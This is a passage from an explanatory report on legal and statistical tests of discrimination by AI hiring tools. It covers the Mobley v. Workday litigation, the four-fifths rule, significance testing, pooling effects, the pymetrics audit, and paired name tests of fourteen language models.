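Workday also argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Lin disagreed, because the federal statutes cover an employer's "agent" and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the work of rejecting applicants to Workday. The ruling matters to other vendors too, since Mobley did not sue any of the employers that turned him down.

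### A nationwide group of older applicants

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

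Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep the people affected from hearing about the case. Certification at this stage only means they receive a notice and can choose to join. Workday can ask her to break up the group after both sides gather more evidence.

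Candidate Skills Match, one of the two tools in dispute, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and labels the match "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Workday said it did not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin thought a "low" label could count as the denial of a recommendation and told the two sides to work out where to draw the line.

She distinguished this from software that only carries out an employer's instructions. If an employer sorted applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refused to interview the older ones, the maker of the spreadsheet software would not be liable. The alleged age cutoff at iTutorGroup was an instruction of this kind, and the EEOC sued the employer.

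Workday also objected that the group would include people who were not qualified for the jobs. That might have been a strong argument in a disparate-treatment case, where applicants normally have to show that they were qualified. Lin pointed out that they don't have to show this to establish adverse impact. An unqualified applicant may have trouble getting damages, but can still object to competing on unequal terms.

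In July 2025, Lin expanded the group to include applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and in December she approved a plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

### The 2026 rulings

On March 6, 2026, Lin decided that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. The part of Title VII applied in *Griggs* now mentions applicants as well as employees, but the matching part of the age law mentions only employees. The federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have therefore concluded that only employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. Lin rejected a similar argument from Workday, so whether applicants can bring these claims now depends on where they sue.

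Press accounts of the March order were confusing, so Bussing (2026), an employment lawyer, went back to the order itself and concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it had changed little. Lin dismissed claims under California law by applicants from other states and a disability claim by an applicant with cancer and asthma, but she allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite both.

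They did so, and on June 22 Lin let both continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the new complaint tied the California claims to Workday's headquarters in the state, where it allegedly designs and runs the tools. Workday may therefore have to answer under California law for its treatment of applicants who live elsewhere.

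In June, Lin also dismissed a new race claim by FaithLinh Rowe, an Asian American plaintiff who had not asked permission to add it. The dismissal did not affect Mobley's own race claim, so race remained part of the case.

| Claim | What Lin decided | Still in the case after June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobley's disparate-impact claims on race and disability | Let them continue in July 2024 | Yes |
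| Disparate-impact claim on age | Let it continue in July 2024 and again in March 2026 | Yes, with a preliminary nationwide group |
| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Dismissed it in July 2024 | No, unless evidence of intent emerges |
| Claims under California law | Dismissed them in March 2026, then let a new version continue in June | Yes |
| Disability claim by the applicant with cancer and asthma | Dismissed it in March 2026, then let a new version continue in June | Yes |
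| Rowe's race claim | Dismissed it in June 2026 | No |

In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the rest of the case ended (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). The case appears to be still pending before her in December 2026, without a trial. None of her rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Workday denies the allegations.

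### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

The plaintiffs first need data on groups of applicants rather than one man's rejections. Workday can retrieve the label that Candidate Skills Match gave an application if the employer consents, and graduation years can roughly indicate age. The result could depend heavily on which labels count as a recommendation. Suppose 20% of older applicants get "strong" and 40% get "good," while 30% of younger applicants get "strong" and 35% get "good." If only "strong" counts, older applicants pass at 0.67 times the younger rate, which would be a warning sign under federal guidelines. If "good" also counts, the ratio is 0.92.

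The plaintiffs also have to show that Workday's tools caused the gap. Workday may argue that its software only reflects what employers ask for. If that is true, the gap might come from the skills listed in the job postings, and the plaintiffs would have a better case against the employers who wrote those postings.

If the plaintiffs prove a gap in the race case, the defense would have to show that the screen is job-related and necessary. A tool that matches applicants' skills to a job posting has an obvious defense if the posting lists skills the job needs. A model that favors applicants who resemble current employees, as the pymetrics games did, would be harder to defend, because after *Griggs* an employer needs evidence that this resemblance is connected to doing the job well.

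The age claim, brought by the largest group of plaintiffs in *Mobley*, is the easiest to defend against. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) and *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), an employer can defeat a disparate-impact claim about age by proving it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer doesn't have to show business necessity, and the applicant can't win just by identifying a better alternative.

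In the race case, the plaintiffs could still propose a less discriminatory alternative. This should be easier with software than it was with Duke Power's tests, because a vendor can train many versions of a model and compare their accuracy and pass rates. However, Title VII forbids adjusting applicants' scores by race, and other efforts to remove a gap can also become disparate treatment, as a later section on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) explains.

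Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons, though. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The plaintiffs will have to do their own analysis, and Workday may already know more about its pass rates than they can find out.

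### State rules at the end of 2026

Several states have their own rules on discrimination by hiring software, and they differ in which theory they adopt:

- **California** covers both. Its regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply to intentional discrimination and to practices with an adverse impact.
- **Illinois** adopts an effects standard. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that "has the effect of" discriminating against a protected group, whatever they intended.
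- **New Jersey** adopts disparate impact in rules issued in December 2025, which cover automated hiring tools.
- **Colorado** included both in the AI act it passed in 2024, which refers to unlawful "differential treatment or impact." The legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026 while lawmakers debated replacing it, so this definition may not be the one in force at the end of the year.

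## Measuring differences in pass rates

Every disparate-impact case starts with a gap in pass rates. One standard test is used to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter, and another whether it could be due to chance. The results depend on which applications are compared, which is the main reason pymetrics and a team of outside researchers came to different conclusions about the company's software.

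### The four-fifths rule

The usual measure of a gap's size is the impact ratio, which compares a group with whichever group did best:

impact ratio = the group's pass rate ÷ the highest pass rate of any group

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on hiring software, gives the example of a personality test scored by an algorithm. In it, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants advance. The pass rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.5.

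The four-fifths rule compares the pass rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC adopted in 1978 to help employers check whether their tests were lawful.

The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind its version of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and taking effect in January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC's action would leave in place the Labor Department's own copy, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Title VII,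 which doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, would not change either, and applicants could still use pass rates to prove adverse impact in court.

Even before these plans, the EEOC called four-fifths "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that a smaller gap could still indicate adverse impact, for example when an employer has discouraged a group from applying. If the employer's reputation deters all but the strongest women, those who do apply may pass at a high rate, and the ratio will look acceptable because it leaves out the women who stayed away.

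The ratio can also make a gap look small when a screen passes nearly everyone. If a screen passes 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold. Yet the screen rejects 2% of A and 10% of B, so an applicant from B is five times as likely to fail.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

The four-fifths rule doesn't account for the number of applicants. A ratio of 0.67 could come from ten people or ten thousand, and with ten it means very little. The usual way to account for sample size is the pooled two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues also used on the pymetrics data.

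Call the two pass rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, with *s*₁ the higher, and the numbers of applicants *n*₁ and *n*₂. The test begins by assuming that the screen really passes both groups at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate, *p̂*, is the total number who passed divided by the total number who applied:

*p̂* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The next step is to divide the observed gap by the amount the gap would typically vary by chance if that assumption were true:

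*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The result is a number of standard deviations, the same unit the Supreme Court used in *Hazelwood*. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96. When two groups have the same underlying pass rate, chance produces a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

The two tests can disagree in either direction:

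| Higher-passing group | Lower-passing group | Impact ratio | *z* | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.2 | No | Yes |
| 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 0.50 | 3.1 | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the gap would vanish if one person in each group had got the opposite result. The employer's screen may be discriminatory, but 20 applicants are too few to show it. In the second row, the gap is probably real, but it is only five percentage points. The third row is the EEOC's personality test, which fails on both the ratio and *z*. So does the exam in *Connecticut v. Teal*, with a ratio of 0.68 and a *z* of about 3.8.

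Relying on significance alone would flag trivial gaps in hiring software, because vendors handle so many applications. With a million applicants in each group, pass rates of 50.0% and 49.8% give a *z* of about 2.8, but almost no one would call that gap a civil rights problem. Relying on the four-fifths rule alone would miss gaps that affect many people. The second screen in the table would pass the rule however many people it was used on, even though at a million applicants per group its five-point gap would mean 50,000 fewer people passing in one group than in the other.

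Bommasani and colleagues counted a gap as adverse impact only if it met both conditions. Courts are less strict. The EEOC noted that they often rely on statistical significance and have found the four-fifths rule inappropriate where it is a poor substitute for a significance test. The agency therefore said it might not accept compliance with the rule as sufficient proof that a screen is lawful, and suggested that employers ask vendors which of the two standards they had used.

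### One screen, several ratios

An impact ratio describes a screen at a particular cutoff. Raising the cutoff usually lowers the ratio, even if nobody's score changes. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's:

| Share of A that passes | Share of B that passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
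| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |

The software is identical in all three rows. A vendor that tested it at the lenient cutoff could truthfully report a ratio above 0.8, while an employer whose cutoff passed only the top tenth of group A would get a ratio less than half as high.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated pass rates using pymetrics's standard cutoff of 0.5. But some clients divided the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others sorted applicants into five tiers. If a client interviewed only the top tier, the groups' actual pass rates could have been much further apart than those in the study, or conceivably closer together if the groups' scores were distributed unusually.

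### How pooling hides gaps

Vendors usually serve many employers, and employers usually fill many jobs. An analyst can calculate one impact ratio for all of these applications together or a separate ratio for each job. Combining them is called pooling, and it can make large gaps disappear. Here 100 people from each group apply for each of two jobs:

| | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | Lower rate divided by higher |
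|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 40% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

A hiring screen can have equal overall pass rates for men and women and still have a severe gap in each job. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a screen that recommends only men to be doctors and only women to be nurses. Its overall pass rates could be equal, but a woman who wanted to be a doctor would have no chance.

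Pooling pass rates across jobs can hide a gap in one job even when no other job has a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose there are ten jobs of equal size. The screens for nine of them pass 60% of both groups, and the screen for the tenth passes 60% of A and 30% of B. B's overall pass rate is then 57% and the pooled ratio is 0.95, even though B applicants for the tenth job pass at half the rate of A applicants.

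Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap in pass rates when no single job has one. Suppose one job passes 80% of applicants from both group A and group B, and another passes 20% of both. If 80 of A's 100 applicants choose the easier job and 80 of B's 100 choose the harder one, the overall pass rates are 68% and 32%. The low pooled ratio of 0.47 reflects only which jobs people applied for. A vendor accused on the basis of pooled figures therefore has as much reason as its critics to ask for a breakdown by job.

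The federal guidelines require employers to assess adverse impact job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling a vendor's applications misapplies a standard that regulators designed for finding discrimination by a single employer. That seems right, since an applicant competes for a particular job. But testing each job separately can hide a consistent gap. If 6 of 10 applicants from group A and 4 of 10 from group B pass in each of 100 jobs, an auditor who tests only the individual jobs will find no statistically significant gap. Across all the jobs, though, 600 of 1,000 applicants from A pass and 400 of 1,000 from B, and *z* is about 8.9. Methods such as the Mantel–Haenszel test avoid both problems by comparing applicants within each job and then combining the evidence.

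### What New York City's audits report

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor examine the tool no more than a year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including the impact ratios. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. That median may be far from the cutoff an employer uses.

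The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't pass or fail the audit. An employer complies by having the audit done, publishing the summary and notifying applicants. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 could still comply, although publishing that number would give rejected applicants a reason to sue under Title VII. A vendor that says its tool "passed" a New York audit might mean that every ratio was above 0.8, or only that an audit took place.

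Even ratios close to 1 would leave many questions unanswered. The audits don't cover age or disability, which are central to *Mobley v. Workday*, or measure whether the tool selects good workers. They also don't test whether the same application would get a different result under another name, so Rule 2 in the earlier example would get a perfect score.

Another weakness is that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool past results from several employers and give them to one auditor. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the guidance's worked example appears to merge all of those results before calculating the ratios, and the guidance never addresses how pooled ratios differ from ratios for each position. An employer could therefore publish an audit that reveals little about its own jobs. They also cite evidence that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether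 it applies to them. If an employer hasn't published an audit, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law didn't cover its software.

### What pymetrics found in its own data

Before outside researchers studied its records, pymetrics had published reassuring figures from its own researchers' study of 60 models built for 26 North American employers over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. The models had evaluated roughly 400,000 candidates. On average, Black candidates passed at 0.93 times the rate of white candidates, Hispanic candidates at 0.97 times the white rate, and women at 0.98 times the rate of men.

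The company argued in its defense that employers should compare its games with the tests they would otherwise use. On conventional tests of cognitive ability, Black test-takers score about one standard deviation lower than white test-takers on average. A cutoff that passes half of the white applicants would pass about 16% of the Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.32. For work samples, in which applicants perform a piece of the job, the same calculation gives 0.60. The researchers argued that models trained to limit the gap between groups, as theirs were, could produce far higher ratios than either kind of test.

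An employer that drops a screen has to replace it, and the replacement could easily have a wider gap in pass rates. But the figures for conventional tests came from earlier research on other people, so they don't show how pymetrics' own applicants would have done on those tests. And a narrower average gap than that of cognitive tests doesn't protect an employer whose particular screen has a wide one.

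The average also hides how much the models differed. The Black–white ratios had a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If they were roughly normally distributed, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8. Averaging ratios differs slightly from pooling applicants, but it hides the worst cases in a similar way.

### The same company's screens, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained a much larger set of records from pymetrics, covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, the company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not change or block the findings.

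The first analysis pooled all the data. Black applicants passed 52.5% of the time and white applicants 58.3%, a ratio of 0.90. The rates for Asian and Hispanic applicants fell in between. No group's ratio came close to the 0.8 threshold, which fits what pymetrics had reported.

They then applied the four-fifths rule and the z-test to each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

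In hundreds of tests, some gaps will look significant by luck, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For each position, an analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a gap at least that large by chance if the true rates were equal. The analyst ranks the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last one, at rank *k*, whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *m* is the number of positions tested. That position and all those before it count as significant. With 772 positions, the limit is about 0.00006 at rank 1 and 0.0065 at rank 100, much stricter than the usual 0.05. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to no more than about 5% of the gaps identified as significant.

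| Group | Pooled pass rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 18.53% |
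| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1.09% |

The last two columns use the corrected results. Gaps by sex were much rarer, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men.

Pooling had hidden these gaps mostly by diluting them. Most positions had no gap large enough to count, and they outweighed the ones that did. If the gaps had mostly cancelled out, as in the two-job example, similar numbers of positions would have disadvantaged Black and white applicants, but 82 disadvantaged Black applicants and only four disadvantaged white applicants.

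Even when positions were grouped by occupation, the averages hid most of the adverse impact. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but one position in six showed adverse impact. The average fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Only eight positions in that group had enough data on Black applicants, and two of those showed adverse impact, so the result is weak evidence about engineering jobs in general.

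The corrected count is better than the uncorrected one for describing pymetrics' models as a whole, because it removes many flukes. But a lawsuit usually concerns one employer's screen, and it would be strange if the strength of a plaintiff's evidence depended on how many unrelated positions a researcher happened to test. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about the EEOC, which might investigate only employers whose positions already show a gap.

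Both counts are probably somewhat too high because the researchers compared each group with whichever group had the highest pass rate at that position. Even when several groups have the same underlying rate, one will usually have the highest observed rate by chance, and the others will look worse by comparison. The correction for multiple positions doesn't address this. The effect is unlikely to explain the main result, though, because chance would also affect white applicants, and they rarely came out worse in these comparisons.

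### Four percentages that are easy to mix up

The study's main result for Black applicants comes in several forms, and they answer different questions.

Of the 1,746 positions, 772 could be tested for a gap affecting Black applicants, and 82 of those (10.62%) showed one. Nobody knows how many of the other 974 would have shown a gap with better data.

The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to one of those 82 positions, or 39,986 applications. It is higher than 10.62% because those positions were large, with an average of almost 500 applications from Black applicants each. This is partly a result of the test itself, since a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant at a position with many applicants.

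The 30.70% is the share of people who sent at least one application to one of the 82 positions. It differs from the share of applications sent to those positions because one person can apply for several jobs. For example, suppose two applicants each apply for one job, neither of which shows adverse impact, and a third applies for three jobs, one of which does. Then one in five applications goes to a position with adverse impact, but one in three applicants applies to such a position.

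The shortfall is the researchers' closest estimate of how many Black applicants lost out because of the gap. It is the number of extra applications that would have passed if Black applicants had passed at the same rate as the most successful group at each of the 82 positions. The total is 11,513, or 7.45% of all applications by Black applicants. None of the earlier figures measures this loss, because many of the 39,986 applications succeeded and many others would have failed under any screen. The shortfall for Asian applicants is larger, at 29,320, but a smaller share of their applications, at 3.75%, because pymetrics received about five times as many applications from them.

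Dividing the shortfall of 11,513 by 39,986 gives 29%. At the positions where gaps existed, Black applicants' pass rate was therefore on average about 29 percentage points below that of the most successful group, compared with six points in the pooled figures.

### Where the gaps come from

Because a pymetrics model always gives identical gameplay the same score, two groups can pass at different rates only if they played the games differently on average and the model used those differences in scoring.

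In a model that adds up game results with a fixed weight on each, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of each game's weight multiplied by the groups' average difference on that game. If group B averages 10 points lower than group A on a test of processing speed and the same on a test of planning, a model that puts 80% of its weight on speed will produce an average gap of eight points, and one that puts 10% on speed will produce a gap of one point. Real pymetrics models used many more features and may not have been simple sums, but the same principle applies.

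Pymetrics's screens could have such different results partly because the company built 555 models. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, but each model learned its own weights from current employees whom a client had chosen as examples. Applicants also varied from job to job, so even a single model could produce a wide gap in pass rates at one position and none at another.

The study does not establish why the groups played differently, or whether the differences had anything to do with the work.

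### Being rejected everywhere

Separately from whether groups pass at different rates, Bommasani and colleagues also examined whether the same individuals kept failing. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed the screen at all four. If each screen had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average for the whole data set, only about 3% would have failed all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten.

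One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's gameplay for 330 days, so a person who did badly on the games took that result to every employer using them. A few of the models, 42 in all, also screened applicants for more than one company. The researchers found no such pattern in an earlier experiment that sent made-up applications to 108 large US companies, where the number of applicants who heard back from nobody was about what independent decisions would produce.

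The rejections were not inevitable for anyone. When the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants on 495 models, even the least successful applicant passed 52, though in practice few people can apply that widely.

Discrimination law protects people only from unfavorable decisions connected to traits such as race or sex, so repeated rejection is not illegal in itself. But repeated rejection makes a gap between groups more harmful. A Black applicant who fails one employer's screen because of how that screen weights the games is more likely than usual to fail the next employer's.

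### What pass rates can't settle

This evidence is stronger than that in most research on hiring software because it comes from real applicants and real scores. Its biggest weakness is that about 60% of applicants did not report their race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, since they had to leave out both people and positions. That is reasonable for the number of positions and applicants affected, but the percentages could be off in either direction. The people who reported their race may have scored differently from those who didn't, and the positions with too little data may have had wider or narrower racial gaps than the rest.

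Not all of these applications fall under US law. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a sensible way to measure gaps across all of them, but not all 82 positions are potential Title VII cases. Racial categories can also mean different things across countries. If Asian applicants in India played the games differently from Asian applicants in California, a gap at an international position might have as much to do with country as with race.

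Even for positions in the United States, the study covers only the first step of a disparate-impact case. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell whether the people who failed would have done the job well. They also had no measure of how well the models' scores predict performance at work (their validity), so they couldn't assess a business-necessity defense. And because they couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models, they don't know whether it could have built a less discriminatory alternative at a similar cost.

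Employers could find out some of this themselves. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told HR Dive that they should check whom the software screens out for each position and, ideally, let a random selection of applicants through to see how they perform. An employer that hires only people the software recommends never learns how the others would have performed. If those who failed the screen do the job as well as those who passed, the employer has been rejecting good applicants needlessly and would struggle to defend any gap in pass rates as a business necessity.

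## Measuring different treatment of identical applications

The direct way to find out whether an applicant would have done better under another name is to submit the same application under both names. Social scientists have tested employers in roughly this way for at least fifty years, and the method needs few changes to work on a language model.

### The paired test, step by step

A paired test of a hiring screen for race goes like this:

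1. Build a profile, with an education and a work history, that suits a real job posting.
2. Make two copies. Give one a name common among White people and the other a name common among Black people. Researchers call these White-coded and Black-coded names.
3. Submit each copy separately, with the same posting and the same instructions.
4. Record whether each copy passes.
5. Repeat with many profiles, postings and names, and count the discordant pairs, in which one copy passes and the other fails.

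If both copies pass or both fail, the name made no difference to the result. The gap therefore depends only on the discordant pairs. Call the total number of pairs *n*, the number in which only the White-coded copy passes *b*, and the number in which only the Black-coded copy passes *c*:

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

This equals the difference between the two groups' pass rates, because a pair in which both copies pass adds one to each group's total and so cancels out.

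McNemar's test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. If names had no consistent effect, a discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either copy, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Subtracting 1 adjusts for pairs coming in whole numbers. By convention, a result above 3.84 is statistically significant. Suppose 20 of 200 pairs are discordant, and 15 of those favor the White-coded copy. The gap is (15 − 5) ÷ 200, or five percentage points, and χ² is (10 − 1)² ÷ 20, or 4.05, which is just significant. If the split were 14 to 6, χ² would be 2.45, and the result would not be significant.

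### What employers did with matched résumés

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), a reanalysis, counts 1,112 openings that received four applications each, two with White-coded names such as Emily Walsh and two with Black-coded names such as Lakisha Washington. According to *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), employers called back 9.65% of the applications with White-coded names and 6.45% of those with Black-coded names. The rate for Black-coded names was 3.2 percentage points lower, or 67% of the rate for White-coded names.

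Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. According to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the researchers sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies from each company, each in a different county, and sent applications in pairs, one with a White-coded name and one with a Black-coded name. They reported that a Black-coded name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use a figure of 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation.

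*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a more recent experiment with employers, found gaps of about the same size. Employers called back about 15% of White men. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men and 1.4 points lower for Black women. For management jobs, the gap for Black men was 5.1 points, three times as large as for office and administrative support jobs.

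An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so in these experiments Kline, Rose and Walters gave each made-up applicant a randomly chosen education and work history. The two groups were therefore equally qualified on average, but the applications in any one pair could differ. Software that processes each application separately can't detect a duplicate, so a tester can change only the name. This makes each discordant pair more informative than it would be with a human employer.

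### Fourteen language models

Gao and colleagues ran this test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the mix of companies in the 2022 experiment, and built four pairs of profiles for each posting, or 24,024 pairs per model. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

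GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed about 91% of the profiles. In 953 pairs only the White-coded copy passed, and in 443 only the Black-coded copy did:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

χ² = (510 − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

The χ² is far above 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Pairing makes the evidence stronger. The z-test used earlier for pass rates treats the two groups as unrelated people and would give a *z* of about 8 for the same data, while the square root of McNemar's χ², which is on the same scale, is about 13.6. Because the four pairs for each posting were not fully independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings at random and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

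The table gives the results for all 14 models, with an asterisk for gaps that are significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Share of profiles passed | Pairs where only the White-coded copy passed | Pairs where only the Black-coded copy passed | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12* for White | 1.92* for men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black | 0.11 for men |
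| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | 0.16 for Black | 0.53* for women |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 for Black | 0.68* for women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | 0.35 for Black | 5.80* for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | 0.37* for Black | 0.03 for women |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | 0.40* for Black | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | 0.61* for Black | 1.85* for women |
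| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | 0.67* for Black | 0.18* for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | 0.70* for Black | 0.41* for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04* for Black | 2.12* for women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | 1.04* for Black | 0.63* for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60* for Black | 0.67* for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01* for Black | 0.84* for women |

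Every model released after 2023 passed the Black-coded copies slightly more often. The difference was statistically significant for nine of these 13 models and could easily be chance for the other four. Two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant under a stricter standard that accounts for testing 14 models. In the gender test, which used 48,048 pairs per model, ten of the 12 later models favored women.

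Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that developers' later training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from text, first pushed results toward Black-coded names and then closer to neutral. This is plausible but untested, and the earlier generation is represented by only one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They also report that models favoring Black-coded names tend to favor women, which would fit a common cause. That pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the 12 later models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is close to zero (about −0.07).

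A model with a small gap can also change many of its decisions when only the name changes. GPT-oss-120b has a race gap of almost zero, but its decision changed with the name in 2,803 pairs, or 12%. It passed only 13% of profiles, so nearly half of the profiles that passed under one name failed under the other. Some of these changes may be noise, because language models can give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero. Submitting the same application twice under the same name would measure that noise, but Gao and colleagues don't report doing this.

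GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of profiles in the study's race test and 45% in its gender test, although both tests were meant to use the same postings and prompt. For most of the other models, the two rates differ by only a few points. GPT-oss-120b's 32-point gap is far larger than any effect of names measured in the study, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

### A clear effect that passes the four-fifths rule

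GPT-3.5-turbo passed roughly 92% of the White-coded copies and 90% of the Black-coded ones, an impact ratio of 0.98. A screen with that ratio would easily pass the four-fifths rule, even though it treated identical applications differently.

The impact ratio can be written in terms of the gap:

impact ratio = 1 − (gap ÷ the higher pass rate)

The ratio of the two groups' pass rates falls below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, only when the gap is more than a fifth of the higher rate. A gap of 2.12 percentage points would fail the rule only if the favored group passed less than 10.6% of the time. Employers in the 2004 experiment called back few people of either race, so their ratio was much worse than that of a model with a similar gap in percentage points.

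| Test | Higher pass rate | Lower pass rate | Gap, in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, 2004 experiment | 9.65% (White) | 6.45% (Black) | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Employers, 2026 experiment | 15% (White men) | 12.9% (Black men) | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 92% (White) | 90% (Black) | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 43.5% (Black) | 40.5% (White) | 3.0 | 0.93 |
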